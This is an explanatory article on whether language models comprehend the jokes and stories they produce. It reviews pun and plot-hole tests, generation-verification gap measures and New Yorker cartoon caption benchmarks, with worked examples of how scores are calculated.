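# Can language models comprehend the jokes and stories they write?

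## What does it mean to produce a joke or a story without comprehending it?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. People use LLMs to write letters and computer code, as well as jokes, stories and scripts. Automatic story writing is older than these models. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) traces it to SAGA II, a 1960 program that composed short Western playlets by choosing at random among branches its author had written. Nobody had much reason to ask whether SAGA II comprehended its playlets. The question has become practical with language models because the program that wrote a story will also answer questions about it, compare it with another story and criticise it.

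Production means writing a joke, story or other text in response to a user's prompt. Many papers call this generation. Comprehension means detecting, explaining, ranking or criticising a text. Both words describe behaviour and imply nothing about inner experience.

### Two specimens and four tests

Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, use this pun as an example:

> I was wondering why the ball was getting bigger; then it hit me.

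"Hit" can mean to strike a body or to occur suddenly to someone, and the sentence supports both senses. The second specimen is a story of four sentences:

> Ilse sold her only car in March to pay the vet. She could not afford another, so for the rest of the year she walked to the bakery where she worked. By June the dog was well enough to go with her. One wet morning in August she drove to work with the dog beside her.

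The last sentence contradicts the second. A researcher can put four kinds of question to a model about either text.

| Test | The ball pun | The story about Ilse |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Is this a joke? | Does the story contradict itself? |
| Explaining | What makes it a joke? | Which sentences clash, and why? |
| Ranking | Will people find it funnier than another joke? | Is it better than another story? |
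| Criticising | What weakens it, and what would improve it? | How serious is the fault, and what would mend it? |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Detection is the easiest to pass without understanding the joke, because many jokes follow a formula, as in "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". Zangari and Marcuzzo identified six such formulas in a standard collection of test sentences. In the collection's test portion, 173 sentences contained one of these formulas, and 171 of them were puns. A program that recognised the formulas and knew nothing else about puns would classify nearly all 173 correctly.

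Asking for an explanation closes most of that loophole. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Who's Laughing Now?*, point out that a yes-or-no verdict can be correct by chance, while a coherent account of why a joke works almost never comes about by accident. But a model can get part of an explanation right and the rest wrong. Zangari and Marcuzzo describe a 2017 competition in which programs did well at detecting puns, less well at locating the word responsible and badly at assigning its two meanings. For stories, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, ask first whether a contradiction exists and then which sentences create it. A model could correctly answer that the story about Ilse contains a contradiction but wrongly attribute it to the dog.

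Ranking jokes or stories takes a different ability from explaining them. A person can explain the ball pun completely and still guess wrongly whether an audience will prefer it to "I bought a boat because it was for sail". In psychology, Dionigi and Cioni (2023) likewise treat comprehension and appreciation as distinct stages in how people process humour. Conversely, a judge might pick the better of two stories by a crude cue such as length and be unable to explain either plot.

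Criticism draws on the other three abilities, but stock criticism requires none of them. "The pacing drags in the middle" fits almost any story, and a critic who says it about the Ilse story has not noticed the car. A critic who notices the car may still suggest deleting the first sentence, which would leave "another" in the second sentence with nothing to refer to.

### What there is to explain in a joke

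Loakman and colleagues list several theories of humour. According to superiority theory, people laugh at those they feel superior to, and according to relief theory, laughter releases psychological energy. Neither theory is easy to turn into a description of sentences, so computational work relies on a third idea, incongruity, which means that something in the joke conflicts with what the audience expects.

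The psychologist Jerry Suls worked this idea into a two-stage model in 1972, which Ritchie (1999) restates as a procedure in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*. A person reads the text and keeps predicting what comes next. If the ending matches the prediction, the reader doesn't laugh. If it conflicts, the reader has met an incongruity, which completes the first stage. In the second stage, the reader searches for a rule that makes the ending follow from the rest of the text. Suls called this a cognitive rule, and it may be a piece of logic, a definition or a fact of experience. A reader who finds the rule laughs, and one who doesn't is puzzled.

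In one of Suls's examples, a jury acquits a man of armed robbery, and he asks whether that means he can keep the money. No word in the joke has a double meaning. The rule is the inference that only the robber would have the money.

In the ball pun, "then it hit me" leads the reader to expect an answer to the puzzle, but the sentence ends there. To get the joke, the reader needs to know the physical sense of "hit" and to know from experience that an approaching object looks larger. An explanation that gives both senses of "hit" but leaves out the approaching ball is therefore incomplete.

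Ritchie doubts parts of this account. Suls supposed that the audience expects the acquitted man to ask whether he may go, but there is no evidence that people predict that line over, say, "thank you". More seriously, the account does not specify which rules make an ending funny and which merely clear up a misunderstanding. Ritchie regards it as a sketch of how a joke delivers its incongruity that leaves open what makes an incongruity amusing. Even in theory, then, a language model could explain a joke by carrying out both of Suls's stages correctly and still have no basis for saying which of two jokes is funnier. Part of what the account lacks may be how easily the audience can process a joke. PsyPost's *Comedy is funnier when it is easier to process* describes experiments by Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz on whether people enjoy comedy more when they can take it in without effort.

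### What holds a story together

Narrative coherence, in the sense researchers can test, means consistency of facts, time, character and cause. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts contradictions in model-written stories into five categories with 19 subtypes. In one factual contradiction, a hospital file names a patient as Michael Johnson, but the patient's identity card reads Robert Wilson. In a contradiction of character, a girl known throughout her school as painfully shy stands up and boasts to her class. Errors of time include events that take too long or happen in two places at once, and errors of cause include effects without causes. The paper also counts breaches of a story's setting, such as an iPhone in Victorian London, and lapses of style.

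Sclar and colleagues give a stricter definition of the kind of plot hole they study, which they call a continuity error. A statement is a continuity error if everything else that is true in the world of the story implies that it is false. Ilse's drive in August meets this definition because the rest of the story implies that she walked. The statement that she always walked also meets it, because the drive implies that she did not. Since logic alone can't determine which sentence is the mistake, Sclar and colleagues ask models for both the sentence that contains the error and the sentence it contradicts.

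Their fuller definition also includes what readers believe about the world. The story about Ilse contains a contradiction only if the reader knows that August falls in "the rest of the year" after March. A reader might also resolve the contradiction by imagining a borrowed car, so even this fairly mechanical test requires some judgement.

Coherence depends more on the events in a story than on how they are told. Scholars of narrative distinguish the fabula, the events in the order they happened, from the discourse, the way the text presents them. A flashback rearranges the discourse without contradicting any of the events. Consistency also doesn't make a story good. A story in which Ilse walks to work in every sentence would be consistent but dull. Liu and colleagues recommend separate measures for different attributes of narrative quality instead of a single benchmark.

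### Why people expect comprehension to come first

People's comprehension of words usually runs ahead of their production. *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence* (D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes this lead as appearing across languages and persisting into adulthood, and Clark's *First Language Vocabulary Acquisition* calls it lifelong. This is partly because producing a word involves choosing from more options. A child who hears "dog" has to pick out the dog from whatever is in view, while a child who wants to name a retriever must choose among "dog", "puppy", "pet" and "animal".

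*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) extends the point to skilled work, where people nearly always need basic understanding to produce expert output. Many good editors could not write a novel, but few novelists would be unable to follow their own plots.

The rule that comprehension comes before production has exceptions. In *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions*, Cannizzaro and Hendriks (2020) tested 32 Dutch children aged two and three. The children put subject and object in the right order when they described a scene, but did worse at choosing the picture that matched the same kind of sentence. A young child who hears "The car is pushing the cow" may think the cow is pushing, because animals usually do the acting. Cannizzaro and Hendriks think this preference for living agents interferes with children's comprehension but does not affect the word order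 they choose when speaking. Sceptics have suggested that such children are repeating memorised forms. The delay is longer for pronouns. According to research cited in *The Development of Temporal Concepts*, children say "him" and "her" from the age of two or three, but before six they usually do not interpret these words as adults do.

Parents of children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, told researchers that their children could say many words they did not understand. D'Souza and colleagues did find that comprehension was ahead of production by a smaller margin in 67 such children. But their questionnaire counted a word as produced only if the child also understood it, so it could not have recorded words the children said without understanding.

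This evidence concerns words and simple sentences, and understanding a joke takes more. But it does show that correct production is weak proof of comprehension when the speaker could have learned the form without its meaning.

### How a language model learns to write

Language models learn forms from a vast collection of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next, throughout the collection. Nearly all the probability after "knock knock" goes to "who's there?", as the essay *The Last Laugh* observes. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

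A second round of training uses human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Typically, a separate model learns to predict these choices, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. When someone picks the funnier of two jokes, that choice rewards the joke without testing whether the model could have explained it. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming.

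*The Generative AI Paradox* proposes that a system trained this way can learn to write expert-like text without a matching ability to understand it. The argument is plausible but far from conclusive, because predicting a punchline well ought to be easier for a system that has worked out the joke. The paper itself allows that training encourages understanding wherever understanding improves prediction. Loakman and colleagues argue that producing jokes is also difficult, since training favours probable continuations and a punchline has to be unexpected. A model can get round this by repeating memorised jokes. *The Last Laugh* reports that when chatbots were asked for their funniest joke in January 2024, several gave old favourites, including the one about scientists who distrust atoms because they "make up everything". Experiments are needed to establish whether models still depend on such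 shortcuts.

### Why jokes and stories make good tests, and how to read the scores

Models readily write jokes and stories, so producing them is seldom the obstacle. Other tests are also becoming less informative. Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) turned to humour in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* partly because models were reaching top scores on existing mathematics and science benchmarks.

Changing a single word can also change the correct answer. Replacing "hit" with "reached" in the ball pun removes the pun, but replacing it with "struck" keeps it, because "struck" has the same two senses. In the story about Ilse, changing "drove" to "walked" removes the contradiction. So researchers can build pairs of texts that look almost identical but have opposite correct answers, which makes it hard for a model to succeed by relying on surface resemblance. *A good pun is its own reword* (Xu, Yuan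 and colleagues, 2024) goes further and tests recognising, explaining and generating puns as three separate tasks.

A model that disagrees with people about whether a joke is funny may merely have unusual taste. Taste can't explain an error about Ilse's car, because a contradiction in a story can be checked against the text.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts in their place. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini search thousands of long stories for contradictions and quote the clashing passages, so their measurement of how well models write stories depends on how well o4-mini comprehends them. A judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric for the ball pun might give one point for each sense of "hit" and a third for mentioning the approaching ball.

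Scores mean little without a chance baseline, the score that guessing would produce. On a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound stories, a program that always answers "no contradiction" is right half the time. In *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026), five models chose the funniest of ten cards in rounds of a party game that people had also played. A random guess would match the human choice one time in ten.

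When a model ranks several texts, researchers compare its ranking with the human one using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. One version, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs on which the two rankings agree and disagree. If people rank four jokes A, B, C, D and a model ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

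Human disagreement limits how high any of these scores can go. If people split 70 to 30 over every pair of jokes, a judge that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a randomly chosen person 70 per cent of the time. No judge can beat this limit, called the agreement ceiling, so a score of 66 per cent would be close to the best possible. Scoring a judge against the majority of a large panel raises the ceiling, because individual tastes partly cancel out. The ceiling should be much closer to 100 per cent for contradictions, though readers can still differ over what counts as one. Sclar and colleagues had at least three people check each contradiction they planted in their short stories, and kept only those that a majority accepted.

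## How is a gap between producing and comprehending measured?

If a model writes the ball pun and then explains it badly, a researcher needs a comparison to call the mistake a gap. The researcher can compare the explanation with the one people would give if they wrote puns equally well, or with the model's own definition of a pun. The researcher can also have the model write four puns and pick one, then check whether the pick is better than a pun drawn at random from the four. Each comparison has its own formula, and a model can do badly on one and well on another.

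### Comparing a model with people who write equally well

*The Generative AI Paradox* compares models with people. Let g(model, t) be a model's score for producing text on a task t, and u(model, t) its score for understanding such text, with g(human, t) and u(human, t) for people. The hypothesis is:

> if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

The term ε is a margin that the paper describes only as reasonably large. Suppose a person and a model both write an acceptable punchline for 80 per cent of set-ups. If the person then picks the original punchline from a list 95 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent, the difference is 0.20, and the hypothesis holds for any smaller ε. The formula doesn't compare the model's understanding with its own production, so a model could judge punchlines better than it writes them and still show this gap against humans.

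The researchers measured understanding in two ways, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models in 2023. One was a selective test covering 13 collections of language tasks, including dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries and everyday reasoning. For production, the model wrote an answer, and three crowd workers voted on whether it was acceptable. For selection, the model had to pick the reference answer from a list of candidates. Workers also took the selection test, and their grades for the human-written reference answers provided the human production score. On 10 of the 13 collections, at least one model beat people at production but trailed them at selection. Both models did so on seven.

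The formula describes a person who both writes and selects, but one group of people wrote the reference answers and another took the selection test. The formula also assumes that people and models write equally well, but the models often wrote better. According to the paper, people who could match the models' writing would select even more accurately. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. Across the tasks, people's production and selection scores rose together more steeply than GPT-4's, as one would expect if the two abilities are more closely linked in people.

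In the other test, which the paper calls interrogative, a model answered questions about text it had just written. For the summary task, the model wrote an article to fit a given summary, then chose from several summaries the one that best fitted its article. The researchers kept only texts that workers had accepted as correct. The models still made frequent errors, more than people did on the same questions.

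But the hypothesis is about people answering questions on their own texts, and nobody measured that. The researchers assumed near-perfect accuracy because collecting texts from people and questioning them would have been complicated. This assumption is reasonable for a paragraph someone has just written, but less safe for long fiction, since novelists do leave continuity errors in finished books.

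A small additional study gives examples of the errors. GPT-4 wrote a two-paragraph story about three friends building a house, in which they spend their breaks sitting on the bare framework and looking at the hills. When the researchers asked what the friends probably did on their last break before the house was finished, GPT-4 answered that they sat on the bare framework, which the walls would have covered by then. Another recorded error is debatable. GPT-4 said the story mentions Bob, the architect, sketching the house once. The researchers marked this wrong because the friends had spent years sketching designs, but the story attributes only one sketch to Bob. The researchers picked these questions because GPT-4 failed them, so the examples don't show how often it fails.

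The order was reversed on one kind of task, in which GPT-4 wrote text under mechanical constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with fixed words in third, seventh and tenth place, and then judged whether the text met them. It was often better at judging than at writing. The paper suggests that precise constraints are easy to check but hard to write under. The quality of a story is harder to check than constraints like these.

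### Comparing what a model can define with what it can use

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from how exams work for people. A teacher asks a few questions and infers that a student who answers them all understands the concept. This inference is safe because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get both the definition and every haiku they write wrong, so a single question exposes the mistake.

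"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which marks any text as a valid use of the concept (1) or an invalid one (0). The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they interpret the concept as f*. A model has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f* on every question in the keystone but differs from f* elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, passing an exam designed for people is little evidence that a model understands the concept.

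In the main experiment, the keystone was a definition. Seven models defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers accepted 94.2 per cent of the definitions. They then set three kinds of task. In classifying, the model said whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generating, it wrote an instance under constraints such as a theme and a compulsory word. In editing, it changed a text so that the text became an instance or stopped being one. The measure is:

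> potemkin rate = share of these tasks the model gets wrong, given that it defined the concept correctly

The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27.5 per cent of the classification questions wrong. The rates for generating and editing are ordinary failure rates.

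The literary techniques matter most for this topic. They include the haiku, the Shakespearean sonnet, analogy, paradox and slant rhyme (a near rhyme). Some of the examples to be classified came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised those.

| Model | Classifying: published rate | Classifying: wrong answers | Generating: failures | Editing: failures | Verdict contradicts its own attempt |
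|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.64 | 32% | 64% | 27% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.47 | 23.5% | 42% | 33% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 24.5% | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.62 | 31% | 17% | 25% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 28% | 25% | 25% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 | 20% | 42% | 58% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.65 | 32.5% | 67% | 44% | 8% |

Each model wrote only one example per technique, so GPT-4o's 25 per cent failure rate in generating examples is three failures out of 12. Differences of that size between models mean little.

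Five of the seven models failed more often when writing an example of a technique than when recognising one, though for GPT-4o the two rates were almost equal. These figures therefore don't show that models produce better than they comprehend. They don't show the reverse either, because a guesser would get half the classification questions right but would almost never write a valid sonnet. The potemkin rate does show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can do anything else with the technique. In the paper's opening illustration, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then, when asked, recognises that it doesn't rhyme.

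Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tests to people who had defined the concepts correctly. Instead, they give examples of failures that, in their judgement, no person who understood the concept would commit. This may overestimate people. One concept is synesis, in which words agree by meaning instead of grammar, and a student could memorise that definition without being able to spot a case. The researchers partly addressed this objection by simulating a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. For the psychological biases, the correct labels were majority votes of three psychologists on Reddit posts, so some of the models' errors may be on cases where experts also disagree.

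A further experiment came closer to testing whether a model comprehends what it has produced. Nine models, the seven above and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, wrote five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, the researchers showed each text to the model that had written it and asked whether it was an example. They called it incoherence when a model wrote a text as an example and then said it wasn't one, or the reverse, and they again doubled the rate so that chance equals 1. The last column of the table gives the undoubled rates. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 35 per cent of the literary items, and o3-mini on 2.5 per cent.

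A model can have low incoherence without understanding a concept. A model that consistently applied a wrong definition of slant rhyme would write bad examples, classify them all as correct and get a perfect score. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on only 2 per cent of the literary items but failed 58 per cent of the literary edits.

### Comparing the draft a model picks with a random one

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, wanted to know whether a model could improve its answers by its own judgement alone, so they left people out of the comparison. *The Generative AI Paradox* had asked models to find a reference answer, which a model might never have written itself. Jiang and colleagues had each model write four answers to a question and choose the best. S_gen is the average score of an answer drawn at random from the four, S_disc is the average score of the answer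 the model chose, and the measure is the difference between discrimination and generation:

> DG-DIFF = S_disc − S_gen

If two of the four answers to an arithmetic problem are right, a model that picks one at random scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect judge scores 1. A model that picks at random has a DG-DIFF of about zero. The two scores being compared come from the same answers, marked the same way, so the difference needs no correction for guessing.

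The experiments tested 14 models, from small versions of Llama 2 to GPT-4-turbo, on school mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. In 54 of 56 cases, the models gained nothing statistically significant by choosing among their own answers. The two exceptions were on trivia, where Llama 2 70B rose from 53.2 to 56.4 per cent and GPT-3.5-turbo from 67.1 to 69.2. GPT-4-turbo's rise from 93.6 to 94.3 per cent in mathematics was not significant. Llama 2 7B did worst, falling from 37.1 to 20.2 per cent on trivia. Part of that fall came from a failure to follow the format, because about a quarter of its choices were not valid option numbers and the researchers scored each of those as its worst answer.

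The lack of a significant gain does not prove that there is none. The strongest models had small positive differences on nearly every task, and Jiang and colleagues observed that the difference tended to grow with a model's ability. They therefore conclude only that models were not *reliably* better at choosing among their answers than at producing them.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar quantity, the generation-verification gap. One model writes many answers and a verifier, which can be the same model or another one, scores them. The gap is the average quality of the answers after filtering or weighting by those scores, minus the average quality of all the answers. When the writer and verifier were different models, a better verifier widened the gap and a better writer narrowed it. Because a model that is right 99 per cent of the time has almost no room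 to improve, the paper also uses a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left. If filtering raises a model from 90 to 95 per cent on a question, the gap is 0.05 and the relative gap is 0.5. If it raises the model from 50 to 55 per cent, the gap is still 0.05 but the relative gap is only 0.1.

On two collections of mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found that the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models with nearly every method of verification. For medium and large models, it was always positive when the verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. One of the collections was the school mathematics on which Jiang and colleagues found no significant gains. The results may differ partly because Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question, while Jiang and colleagues offered a choice of four.

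Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, took the idea to fiction, where there is no answer key. They use a quality function Q, which gives any response to a prompt a score between 0 and 1. Then:

> G = average Q of a single draft
>
> V(N) = average Q of the draft the model ranks highest among N of its own drafts
>
> generation-verification gap = V(N) − G

A model has the gap if this difference, V(N) − G, is above zero for some number of drafts N. With four drafts, each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, V(4) − G equals DG-DIFF. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* and *Rubric Curriculum RL* report different results on this same measure, but the results come from different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other.

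Motwani and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and chose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, the outside judge, preferred the chosen story to a single draft more than half the time, even when the model chose between only two drafts. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for the 8B model. The researchers then used such comparisons to train the 4B model as a writer.

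Q is the weak point in this evidence. For example, if Qwen3 and GPT-5.2 are both biased toward ornate prose, the chosen stories will win whether or not readers find them better. This problem doesn't arise in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong.

The term itself has more than one meaning. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three classes of generation-verification gap. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. A computational gap exists because checking a solution can be easier than finding one. An aesthetic gap is the ability to recognise fine prose without being able to write it, and is the hardest to measure objectively. Their own formula concerns facts and involves no drafts. It sets a model's accuracy on questions such as "What is the capital of France?" beside its accuracy in judging claims such as "The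 capital of France is London", after a correction for guessing:

> corrected verification = accuracy − max(α, 1 − α)

Here α is the share of false claims. If one claim in ten is false, a model that accepts everything is right 90 per cent of the time, and the correction reduces its score to zero. When half the claims are false, a perfect judge scores 0.5 after the correction and a perfect answerer scores 1, so the two corrected scores are still not on the same scale.

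Davidson and colleagues found that two recent models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, could judge claims about some past share prices and basketball scores that they could not supply themselves. The researchers also produced the opposite pattern in smaller open models by teaching them an invented fact and then training them on a changed version of it. These models gave the new version when asked an open question, but accepted both versions when asked to judge claims.

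### How the wrong options change the score

The result of any selection or detection test depends on the alternatives to the correct answer. A model that can tell the ending of the ball pun from "because it was for sail" may not be able to tell it from "then it reached me".

*The Generative AI Paradox* tested whether GPT-4 could pick the right summary of a news article. When the wrong options were summaries of unrelated articles, it was right every time. When they were fluent summaries with a subtle factual error, its accuracy fell to 19 per cent, while people's accuracy stayed high. To make these harder options, the researchers replaced up to two names or similar details in the source article with others from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered version.

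If the list had fewer than five options, guessing would have scored at least 25 per cent, so the fall is too large to mean only that GPT-4 could not tell the summaries apart. It would have been preferring the false ones, possibly because it had written them, while people had written the correct ones. Crowd workers in the same study often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones for their length and style, and GPT-4 may have had similar preferences. Some of the drop could then reflect those preferences more than a failure to notice the error.

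Jiang and colleagues made the same kind of change in the other direction. They replaced a model's wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided its wrong mathematics answers by 100. DG-DIFF rose in both subjects, and on trivia the models were now far better at choosing answers than at producing them. Since the models themselves had not changed, the difference, whether positive or negative, depends on the alternatives as well as the model. A study that reports the difference without describing the alternatives is therefore incomplete.

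### How one model can have both gaps

Suppose a model writes two drafts of a story and has to choose between them. Quality runs from 0 to 1, the model's drafts average 0.50, and two drafts for the same prompt differ by 0.20 on average. If the two drafts in a pair have mean quality m and differ by d, the better one is worth m + d/2 and the worse one m − d/2. A judge who picks the better draft with probability q can expect:

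> q × (m + d/2) + (1 − q) × (m − d/2) = m + d × (q − 0.5)

With the averages filled in, the expected quality of the chosen draft is 0.50 + 0.20 × (q − 0.5).

| Who chooses | Picks the better draft | Calculation | Quality of chosen draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% | 0.50 + 0.20 × 0 | 0.50 |
| The model | 60% | 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 | 0.52 |
| A person | 85% | 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.35 | 0.57 |
| A perfect judge | 100% | 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 | 0.60 |

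The draft the model chooses is better on average than a single draft, so the model has a positive generation-verification gap of 0.02. But it picks the better draft 25 percentage points less often than the person does. If the person's own stories also average 0.50, the two write equally well, and the model shows the gap against humans that *The Generative AI Paradox* describes. The same model can therefore improve its writing by judging its own drafts and still judge stories much worse than people who write no better than it does.

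The calculation assumes that a judge's accuracy does not depend on how far apart the drafts are. It probably does, since a large difference is easier to see. Suppose half the pairs differ by 0.05 and half by 0.35, so the average difference is still 0.20. A model that guesses on the close pairs and is right 70 per cent of the time on the others is 60 per cent accurate overall, and its chosen drafts average 0.535. If it is instead right 70 per cent of the time on the close pairs and guesses on the others, its accuracy is the same, but its chosen drafts average only 0.505.

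Motwani and colleagues prove a general version for two drafts. The gap equals the average difference in quality between the drafts multiplied by the judge's accuracy above chance, with each pair weighted by how much its drafts differ. The gap can therefore disappear either because the judge cannot tell good drafts from bad or because the drafts are too alike for the choice to matter. If the drafts in the example differed by only 0.02, even the person with 85 per cent accuracy would gain just 0.007. The gap turns negative when a judge tends to favour the worse draft. At 45 per cent accuracy, the chosen drafts in the original example would average 0.49.

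High initial accuracy makes some of the null results in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* hard to interpret. GPT-4-turbo answered 93.6 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly before choosing between its answers, so at most about 12 per cent of pairs would contain one right answer and one wrong one. Its gain of 0.7 points from choosing could mean that it judges answers poorly, or that it judges them fairly well but seldom had a wrong answer to reject.

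## Can models explain why a joke is funny?

A model can hardly explain a joke correctly by luck, so the hard part of testing is judging whether an explanation is correct and complete. Most of the experiments use cartoon captions and puns, where a reader can state the point of the joke fairly exactly.

### The New Yorker cartoons

Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers compete to supply one. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, turned 14 years of this contest into three tests. In matching, a model sees a cartoon and five captions and picks the one written for that cartoon. The other four were written for different cartoons, but all five were finalists, so all are good jokes. Random guessing scores 20 per cent. In explanation, the model explains a caption as if to a friend who doesn't get it. In ranking, it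 picks which of two captions people rated higher.

The best model that worked from the images, a version of the picture-and-text model CLIP, matched 62 per cent of the captions, while people matched 94 per cent. Part of this gap arose because the model understood the drawings poorly. When the researchers replaced each drawing with human-written descriptions, GPT-4 matched 84.5 per cent. But these descriptions noted what was unusual about the scene, which in a cartoon is often the incongruity itself, so they did part of the first of Suls's two stages for GPT-4.

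To test explanations, one of the researchers explained 651 captions, skipping any they did not understand. Crowd workers compared these explanations with GPT-4's and preferred the human one in 68 per cent of pairs. All three workers chose the human explanation in 39 of the 130 test cases, and in most of those GPT-4 had misunderstood the scene. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and in the caption one of them says they dislike modern architecture. GPT-4 mistook the hole for the modern architecture. All three workers chose GPT-4's explanation in eight cases, and in three of those the human explanation contained a slight mistake.

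Newer models have narrowed the gap in matching. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 matched 83 per cent of captions from the images alone and o4-mini 75 per cent. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 per cent for GPT-4o and 62 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B, the best of ten open models. Another of the ten, Google's Gemma 4, scored 22 per cent, but it also scored only 13 per cent at counting the characters in a comic, so its low matching score may be due more to the set-up than to a poor grasp of humour.

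Hessel and colleagues' human score of 94 per cent is less reliable than it looks, because it came from three people, two of whom wrote the paper and one of whom was familiar with the project. Vural and colleagues gave the test to 21 people with no special experience, who scored 53 per cent, and to one expert caption writer, who scored 100 per cent. o3 is 30 points ahead of the ordinary readers and 17 behind the expert, so whether the matching test still shows a gap between models and humans depends on which humans take it.

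Matching a caption to a cartoon is also weak evidence that a model understands the joke. In one of Vural and colleagues' examples, a giant amoeba occupies an airline seat and the right caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." One of the other captions mentions a bar and another mentions a medical bill. A model can choose correctly by connecting "single-celled" with the amoeba, even if it doesn't see that the speaker is treating the amoeba as an inconsiderate passenger. OpenAI's models may have a further advantage, because Vural and colleagues note that the company has an agreement with the magazine's publisher that may have exposed its models to more writing in the magazine's style. Nothing shows that the models trained on the captions.

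### Marking an explanation point by point

Crowd workers may prefer one explanation to another because of its style. Some researchers now use an LLM judge with a human reference instead. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), for instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores explanations of New Yorker captions from 1 to 5. Narad and colleagues made the scoring more exact with a test called HumorBench. They took about 300 captioned cartoons, described each drawing neutrally, and broke each joke into one to three elements, single facts that a correct explanation must include.

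In one cartoon, a politician at a podium in a forest tells an audience of animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." The joke's first element is that people insult politicians by calling them weasels, and the second is that "weasel" here means both the animal and the insult. The model explains the joke in up to 200 words, and GPT-4o passes or fails the explanation on each element separately, regardless of how good the joke is.

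The researchers started with 655 elements and had GPT-4o grade sample explanations ten times. They rewrote or dropped the elements on which its grades kept changing, leaving 499. A former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* checked 30 of the annotations and found them fair.

OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5 per cent of the elements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 about 80 per cent each. On the 100 elements that models missed most often, o3 scored 60 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54 per cent. Those scores are low partly because the 100 elements were chosen for how often the tested models missed them.

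Narad and colleagues advise reading the scores as upper bounds because the judge is lenient. Their own check points the other way for the best models. On 300 explanations that human experts had also marked, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 92 per cent of the time. It passed 14.8 per cent of the answers the experts had failed, and failed 6.5 per cent of those they had passed. If p is the share of elements a model really covers, the judge will report:

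> measured score = 0.935 × p + 0.148 × (1 − p)

The measured score equals the real score, p, at about 69 per cent. The judge overrates models below that point and underrates models above it, because a strong model's answers are mostly right, which gives the judge more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. For o3's measured 87.5 per cent, the formula gives a real score of about 92. For its 60 per cent on the hard set, the formula gives about 57, though the judge may make more mistakes on difficult jokes than these rates imply.

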